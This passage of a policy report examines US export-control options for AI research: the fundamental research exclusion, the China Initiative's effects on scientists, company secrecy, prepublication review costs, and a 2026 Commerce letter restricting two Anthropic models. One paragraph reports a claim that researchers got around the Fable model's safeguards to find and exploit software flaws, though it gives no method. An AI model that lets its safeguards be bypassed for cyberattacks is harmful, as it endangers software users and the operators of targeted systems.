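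A brief from Stanford SCCEI, a centre that studies China's economy, summarises work by Yu Xie and colleagues on scientists of Chinese descent. After the initiative began, departures from the United States rose by 75%, and two thirds of those who left went to China. In a survey, 61% of respondents had considered leaving and 45% avoided applying for federal grants. These are correlations, and some of the scientists would have left anyway because China was raising pay and building laboratories at the same time. Scientists who were afraid may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

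In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of the NIH investigations. They compared 35,140 life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first, so that events affecting both groups cancel out.

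Average yearly citations per scientist fell from 383.8 to 147.4 in the group with Chinese coauthors, and from 114.0 to 47.9 in the other. Both fell sharply because newer papers have had less time to attract citations. The calculation uses logarithms to compare proportional changes:

$$\ln\frac{147.4}{383.8} - \ln\frac{47.9}{114.0} \approx -0.09.$$

So the first group did about 9% worse than the second. After adjusting for differences between the scientists, Jia and colleagues estimated the loss at 10.5%. The number of papers on medicine and life sciences fell by only about 2%.

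This estimate is causal if the two groups would have followed the same path without the investigations. Their paths were similar beforehand, and the gap had already appeared in 2019, before the pandemic. Still, fewer citations need not mean worse research. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China began to cite American work less after 2016, which would reduce citations most for Americans with Chinese colleagues, even if their papers were as good as before.

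The NIH result counts against the view that disclosure rules are harmless. JASON had expected the rules to harm little research. The NIH was largely enforcing disclosure and restricted no field of science, yet scientists told Jia and colleagues that they had become reluctant to start projects with researchers in China. Some had lost funding or found it harder to recruit students. But the harm may come more from how officials investigate, including the threat to people's jobs, than from having to disclose.

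The China Initiative and the NIH's campaign can show that scientists respond strongly to official suspicion, but not how they would respond to a new definition in the EAR, because neither campaign changed the exclusion. The NIH study also covers life sciences, where government grants matter more than in much of AI.

### Whether restrictions cost more than they protect

The universities' evidence is weakest on whether controls do more harm than good. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016) describes the burden of existing controls. A large university may own 100,000 pieces of equipment, some of them controlled. For each controlled item, it may have to keep foreign students away, apply for a licence or use a worse alternative. Some researchers had abandoned projects, though the report's committee admitted that this was "difficult to document".

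The benefits of control are at least as hard to document, because nobody can observe what a rival would have learned without the controls. Universities mostly judge a rule by whether it slows American science, while security officials judge it by whether it slows China more. Suppose a rule delays American work in some field by one month and Chinese work by three. Science slows in both countries, but the American lead grows by two months. If the delays are reversed, science still slows in both countries, and the American lead shrinks by two months.

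Flynn and colleagues' results look more like the second case. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8–11% less productive after 2016 and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Researchers in China who had relied on American science saw little or no decline in output. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) found signs that China had lost too. The fields where the investigations hurt American scientists most also grew more slowly in both countries. This is a correlation between fields, and other factors may have slowed them.

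This is the best support for the universities' view, but it does not settle the question. The effects of general hostility are a poor guide to those of a carefully drawn restriction, because hostility affects people who do nothing sensitive and may leave important secrets unprotected. Counts of papers would also miss the main benefit of a successful control, which might be that China took longer to build a single weapon.

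### Closing projects and keeping people

Supporters of tighter rules can reply that the government could close the most sensitive projects and still welcome foreign scientists to the rest. A National Academies committee proposed something similar in 2022, and American companies already employ foreign researchers on secret work. In principle, a few closed laboratories should do little to discourage someone who wants to study machine learning.

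If officials close a project to everyone without special permission, a Chinese student can reasonably see it as a rule about the project. The student is more likely to see a judgement about Chinese people if officials exclude Chinese nationals from an ordinary laboratory. The decline that Flynn and colleagues found reached even people without professional ties to China, which suggests that excluding people by nationality would have wider effects than restricting a project.

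In AI, the approach would also have the same problem as JASON's project reviews, because officials can't tell in advance which proposals on training methods will matter. If they closed all such work, they would no longer be keeping most of the field open.

### Who gains from open AI research

AI is a difficult case for both sides because published research helped both American and Chinese companies. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion article in a student newspaper, argues that Americans trained the people who are now overtaking them. It says that as recently as 2021, Chinese universities mostly adapted American language models to the Chinese language. By 2024, a team that included the Chinese company ByteDance had won the best paper award at NeurIPS.

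Citation data also show China catching up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks the 100 most cited AI papers of each year. Between 2021 and 2024, the number with authors at American institutions fell from 64 to 46, and the number with authors in China rose from 33 to 41. Some papers count for both countries. Some of the American decline may reflect secrecy, since companies worldwide wrote 17 of the top 100 in 2021 and six in 2024.

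China's progress weakens the Corson panel's argument and strengthens the one from 2009. The United States has a smaller lead to protect it when something leaks, but it also has more to learn from abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups now build on Kimi and on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The start-ups use these models because they are cheap and good. An American university that cut itself off from Chinese groups could still read their papers, but it would hear about unpublished work later.

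The leading American companies can study what Chinese developers publish, while Chinese developers have to guess at many American methods. These companies have kept their lead while publishing less, which weakens the strongest version of the universities' claim. But they still recruit people who trained in open laboratories, so their success does not show that the country could close those laboratories and stay ahead. The harm from closing them might take ten years to appear, as fewer good students arrived and fewer became senior researchers.

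The Quincy Institute argues that broad American barriers would drive talented people towards Beijing and offset China's disadvantages, such as censorship and strict data rules. That is possible, though many of the Chinese students who stopped coming to the United States after 2016 chose other English-speaking countries, so American allies probably benefited from their choice more immediately than China did.

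### The harm from visas and budgets

The newest figures on talent are worrying, but a narrower exclusion did not cause them, because BIS has not narrowed it. The Stanford HAI report gives the net flow (arrivals minus departures) of leading AI authors and inventors into the United States. The 12-month average fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These appear to be monthly numbers, in which case the annual net gain fell from about 3,900 people to about 300. The country still has about 220,000 such people, so their total number is not about to collapse.

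Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of the same report, describes an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI scholars moving to the United States. The full report's data measure net flow, though, so some of the fall may come from people leaving. They also exclude talent in China, so they may miss some moves between the two countries.

Part of the decline is worldwide. The consulting firm BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) reports that international moves by people with doctorates fell by 19% in a year, and that English-speaking countries lost ground to continental Europe. The NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay* (2025) reports that 75.8% of foreign students who earned doctorates at American universities in 2024 intended to stay in the country, up from 72.0% in 2018.

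International enrolment in science and engineering also fell by 9% between 2024 and 2025, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, mainly because 24% fewer master's students came from India. Export rules are unlikely to be the reason, since Indian students are not the target of the research security campaign and many master's students take courses without joining a research project.

The AAU itself blames a growing brain drain on deep cuts to federal research funding, the administration's conflict with universities, and proposals to deter foreign talent. *The National Security Rationale for U.S.-Funded Academic Research*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that the administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard and paused or cancelled about $400 million to Columbia. A laboratory that loses its grant may have to let researchers go, even if they are free to publish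 their work.

Universities weaken their case when they use these losses to defend the exclusion, because Congress could restore the money and ease visa rules while still narrowing the definition. But the government could do more to preserve the American lead by fixing those problems than by controlling unpublished university research. The National Academies' *United States Needs New Strategy to Recruit and Retain STEM Talent* (2024) calls for a government-wide strategy to attract and keep foreign scientists, which would be useful whether or not BIS changed its rules.

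## What a narrower exclusion would reach when companies do the frontier work

Companies build almost all of the leading AI models and keep many of their best methods secret. The fundamental research exclusion already doesn't cover those methods, so narrowing it would not affect them. The change would mostly affect people who intend to publish, most of whom work at universities.

### Who builds the models and what they publish

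The research group Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of notable AI models, chosen for technical advances, historical importance or high citation counts. Stanford HAI counted 95 models on the list from 2025. Companies built 87, companies and universities together built five, and universities alone built one. The list doesn't include every model, but Epoch's selection is unlikely to explain such a large gap between companies and universities.

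The models that took the most computing power to train also came from companies. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025, from a sample of about 500 AI supercomputers, that the private sector's share of computing power had risen from about 40% in 2019 to about 80%. Their sample covers only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers.

Companies still publish many papers, accounting for 11.5% of AI publications worldwide in 2024 and about a quarter of those in the United States. Universities accounted for 68.1% worldwide. But companies reveal less about their main products. Developers released no training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it fully open source for only four. In 2020, about as many models came with open training code as without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or of the datasets used to train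 them.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the Stanford figures.

Some companies also review their own researchers' papers before publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and now required more approvals. The embargo is three times as long as the 60 days the Corson panel would have given the government in 1982. Google's reason was commercial, but the embargo affects Chinese readers in the same way as a government hold would.

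### Secret methods that need no licence

A company's training recipe is some of the most valuable knowledge in AI. It includes the mixture of data, the order of the training stages, and hundreds of settings that its engineers found by trial and error. The exclusion does not cover a secret recipe, but neither does the control list, so the company can usually explain the recipe to a Chinese engineer in California without a licence.

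Companies have their own reasons to keep a recipe from rivals in China or anywhere else, and they can protect it with employment contracts, trade secret law and computer security. Their interests overlap with the government's, but not completely. A company that loses a recipe bears the commercial loss but not the military one, so it may spend less on security than the government would like. Contracts are also hard to enforce against an engineer who has moved to Beijing.

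BIS could close this gap by listing training methods, but doing so would burden the companies' foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on model weights would mainly restrict employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and would make foreign researchers much harder to recruit. A control on training methods would affect more employees, because people can discuss a method without access to the weights.

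If training methods were on the list, a company's intent to publish would also matter more. It is unclear whether a paper under a six-month commercial embargo would still count as "intended to be published". A company could argue that it had only postponed publication, and BIS could reply that the company had decided to keep the result proprietary for now.

### Six cases under four measures

The table applies each of the four ways of narrowing the exclusion on its own. It assumes that:

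- a rewritten definition would say that research on training large models is not fundamental;
- a bar on partners would stop federally funded researchers from working with listed institutions, as NSF's proposed ban would;
- a review law would make everyone get clearance before publishing training methods or powerful weights;
- a list entry would cover unpublished training methods and weights.

The doctoral student is Chinese and works at an American university on a federal grant. The listed university is on the Entity List. The professor has a federal grant, Chinese students and a part-time job at an American AI company.

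| Case | Rewritten definition | Bar on partners | Prepublication review | List entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign doctoral student's paper on training methods | The draft loses the exclusion but needs no licence, because it is not on the control list | No change, because the student has no post at a listed institution | The paper waits for clearance, but the student can keep working on it without a licence | No change, because the exclusion frees results meant for publication |
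| Joint paper with a listed university | Sending drafts needs a licence, because the Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR | Forbidden if a federal grant pays for it | The paper waits, and sending drafts needs a licence in the meantime | No change, because the exclusion still applies |
| Company's unpublished training recipe | No change, because it never had the exclusion | No change, because no federal grant pays for it | No change, because the company never tries to publish it | Sharing it with Chinese engineers needs a licence, because it is now listed |
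| Company's published paper | Drafts lose the exclusion but need no licence, and the finished paper stays free | No change, unless a federal grant paid for the work | The paper waits, and the company may decide to keep the method secret | No change, if the company meant to publish all along |
| American open-weight release | No change after release, because published technology is outside the EAR | No change, unless a federal grant paid for the work | The release waits for clearance | Weights the company has not committed to publishing need a licence, but released ones do not |
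| Professor who also works at a company | University results lose the exclusion, while the company's secrets never had it | No change, unless the company itself is listed | University papers wait, but the company's secrets never reach a reviewer | Telling Chinese students the company's methods needs a licence, but discussing the university's results does not |

Only the list entry affects the company's recipe. Rewriting the definition creates a new licence requirement only for the joint paper with a listed university.

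Combining the list entry with the rewritten definition would change the student's case most. The student's own draft would be listed technology outside the exclusion, so the professor might need a licence to discuss it with the student. The company's recipe would be no better protected than under the list entry alone. So adding the new definition would mainly extend the control from methods companies want to keep secret to methods their inventors plan to publish within months.

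The professor's case would be the hardest to police. A university can lock up a controlled manual, but it can't easily tell whether a professor's advice to a student comes from work on campus or at the company. Suppose the professor says that a certain setting will make the model unstable at a larger scale. The remark might need a licence if the professor learned this at the company, but the same remark from a professor who learned it on campus would not. A cautious university might make the professor choose between the company job and the Chinese students.

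Adding open weights to the control list would have little effect unless BIS also made an exception to the rule that exempts published technology, as it has for files used to 3D-print guns. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so any export control has to apply before publication. Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise constitutional questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build the usual protections for speech into any licensing system.

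The review column is based on a law that covers everyone. A review clause in federal grants would not apply to papers or weights that companies produce with their own money.

### How many papers reviewers would have to read

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024. Some 62,500 of them were in online repositories, of which arXiv is the main one for AI. An American review law would cover only papers by people in the United States. About 7.3% of all AI publications had American authors, but the country was unknown for 39.3%. Among publications with a known country, the American share was

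$$\frac{7.3}{100 - 39.3} \approx 12\%.$$

If the same share applies to repositories, Americans posted about 7,500 AI papers there in 2024. The share may well be higher, because leading American groups post much of their work online, so 25%, or about 15,600 papers, is a reasonable upper estimate. Both counts are probably too low for 2026, since the field has kept growing.

The number of full-time reviewers needed is

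$$S = \frac{N h}{H},$$

where $N$ is the number of papers a year, $h$ is the total hours spent on each, and $H$ is the number of hours a reviewer can give to papers in a year, here 1,500. The amount of work depends mostly on how carefully people read.

| Kind of review | Hours per paper | Reviewers for 7,500 papers | Reviewers for 15,600 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour for every paper, then 40 more for one in 20 | 2.5 on average | About 13 | 26 |
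| Two people for four hours each | 8 | 40 | 83 |
| As thorough as the lattice review | 42 | 210 | 437 |

The last row is a guess based on the panel of 21 cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's four lattice papers in November 2026. If each had spent just one eight-hour day, the assessment would have taken 42 person-hours per paper.

A government could afford any of these, although 437 people with the right skills would be hard to hire on official salaries. The common objection that there are too many AI papers to review is therefore weaker than it sounds. Reviewers' mistakes would be a bigger problem. Suppose one paper in 1,000 would help a rival, and reviewers catch 80% of those but also hold back 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 7,500 papers, they would stop about six dangerous ones and 375 harmless ones. The 80% is generous, because nobody can reliably predict which training methods will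 work at scale.

Delay would affect everyone. If clearance took 60 days, about 1,200 American papers would be waiting at any moment ($7{,}500 \times 60/365$). Chinese, British and Canadian researchers working on the same problems could post theirs immediately and take the credit. Some American authors would presumably drop the technical details most likely to hold up a paper, which would make it less useful to Americans too.

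The reviewers would also never see the recipes that companies keep secret. The law might encourage companies to keep more recipes secret, because a company unsure whether to publish could avoid the review by not publishing.

### The letter that took two models offline

The government showed in 2026 that it could restrict a company's AI without changing the exclusion or the control list. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including foreign staff in Anthropic's American offices, could access Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, the company's two most advanced models. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

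A company had told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on Fable and use the model to find and exploit software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the result a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor, the government already knew about them, and other public models could find them too.

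Commerce used an "is informed" letter, with which it can tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But this one was unusual in at least three ways, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

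- Commerce treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the 2025 entry had covered only weights.
- It treated remote use of the model as an export, despite three BIS opinions that using software over a network is not one.
- It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the licence requirement to foreigners from every country.

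The second point was probably the weakest part of the government's case. The deemed export rule requires someone to "release" technology or source code to a foreigner, but Fable's users only get answers to their questions and never see the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that rivals can use distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. But the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of slow and imperfect copying therefore does not seem to be enough to make access a release.

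Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Commerce let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos again and dropped the requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees, as Tech Policy Press reported. Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, so a court is now less likely to decide whether the letter was lawful.

The exclusion played no part in the dispute, because Anthropic did not plan to publish the models. But the June letter still matters for the exclusion, because Commerce can send such letters about items that are on no control list, and so could send one about a secret training recipe. Two of the legal doubts about the June letter would not apply there, because a recipe is plainly technology and explaining it to an engineer plainly releases it. Commerce would still need a lawful reason to restrict that engineer,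 and holding a Chinese passport does not make someone a military intelligence officer.

Commerce's power under the military intelligence rule covers only items subject to the EAR, so the exclusion protects a university group from this kind of letter as long as the group intends to publish. If BIS removed training methods from the definition of fundamental research, it could send the group such a letter about its unpublished results without first adding anything to the control list. The table leaves out this effect, and universities have good reason to worry about it after seeing how quickly Commerce acted against Anthropic.

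### Early access by agreement

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a classified test of a model's hacking abilities determines whether the order covers it. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models.

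That disclaimer became harder to believe two weeks after the Anthropic letter. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this bad news. The administration approved a wider release in July.

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, that the export order served as a threat to every other developer. On this view, companies volunteer because they have seen what can happen if they refuse. The argument is persuasive for OpenAI, which changed its launch at short notice. But one delayed launch does not show what would happen to a company that refused a request under the finished framework.

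The administration completed that framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders still don't know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether companies can also share their models with foreign governments. These are bigger problems than in an ordinary voluntary programme, because a company can't easily challenge a standard it hasn't seen.

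Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that companies submit closed models under the framework, and that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. BIS drew much the same line in 2025, when it exempted published weights. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same ones. An American company that accepts a delay may therefore compete against a Chinese model that anyone can download immediately.

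The framework covers finished models and what they can do, not papers about how to train them. A company would not have to show anyone a method that made training ten times cheaper until that method produced a model that could hack.

### NSPM-11 and the protection of frontier models

On 5 June, between the executive order and the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it is about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster. Its one paragraph on protecting frontier AI, section 4(c), gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies".

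The agencies may share intelligence about threats, attack a company's systems to find weaknesses, help vet its staff, and improve the security of its data centres. They may also work with the company on security research that it could not do alone. The paragraph mentions distillation by name.

GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as directing agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries. That is a fair description of the aim, but the agencies can only help companies that agree to it. The memorandum's published text refers to academia as a source of talent but does not mention fundamental research, NSDD-189 or the publication of results. Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

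This approach is better suited to protecting the companies' secrets than a narrower exclusion, because it secures the recipes and weights where they are kept. Vetting comes closest to addressing the House investigators' concern about know-how. But it could repeat the harm that earlier investigations did to universities if agencies treated Chinese birth or foreign names as warning signs instead of looking for undisclosed ties and unusual behaviour.

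### What universities contribute to company research

Supporters of a narrower exclusion can answer that universities still matter, even if they build few leading models, because they train the companies' researchers and invent some of the methods. Both claims are true, but one supports controls better than the other.

According to the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index, 70.7% of new AI doctorates in North America went into industry in 2022, up from 40.9% in 2011. So a rule that made doctoral training harder for foreigners would affect AI companies a few years later, mainly by reducing the number of people they could hire, since most foreign graduates stay in the United States.

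The share of ideas that comes from universities is harder to measure. Universities produce more of the 100 most cited AI papers each year than companies do, and in 2024 Stanford had seven, as many as Google. But citations undercount what companies invent, because nobody can cite methods that companies keep secret.

Another way is to take apart a model whose developer described it. In its 2023 paper on the first Llama model, Meta credited several borrowed components:

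| Component | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Basic design of the model | Google |
| SwiGLU | Helps each layer process its inputs | Google |
| Rotary embeddings | Tell the model where each word is | Zhuiyi, a Chinese company |
| Byte-pair encoding, adapted for language | Splits text into pieces | University of Edinburgh |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers inside the model in a workable range | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich |
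| AdamW | Adjusts the weights during training | University of Freiburg |

Half of these came from universities. This is only one model, and the count weights every component equally even though the transformer matters more than the rest. Still, universities contributed more than the count of notable models suggests. But all three of their contributions came from Europe, where a new American definition of fundamental research would not have applied. Congress worries about ideas moving from the United States to China, and the idea from Zhuiyi moved the other way.

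American universities have contributed important methods too. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published in 2022, speeds up a central step in the transformer by moving less data in and out of a chip's main memory. Developers in both countries use it. Supporters of prepublication review would want to catch papers like this, and in this case a reviewer might have seen the paper's value, because the speed-up was measurable on ordinary hardware.

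Even then, withholding the paper would also have kept the method from American companies. Officials could have shared it confidentially with a few of them, but would have had to choose which ones. Other researchers could not have tested or improved it in the meantime, and a group abroad might have published something similar first.
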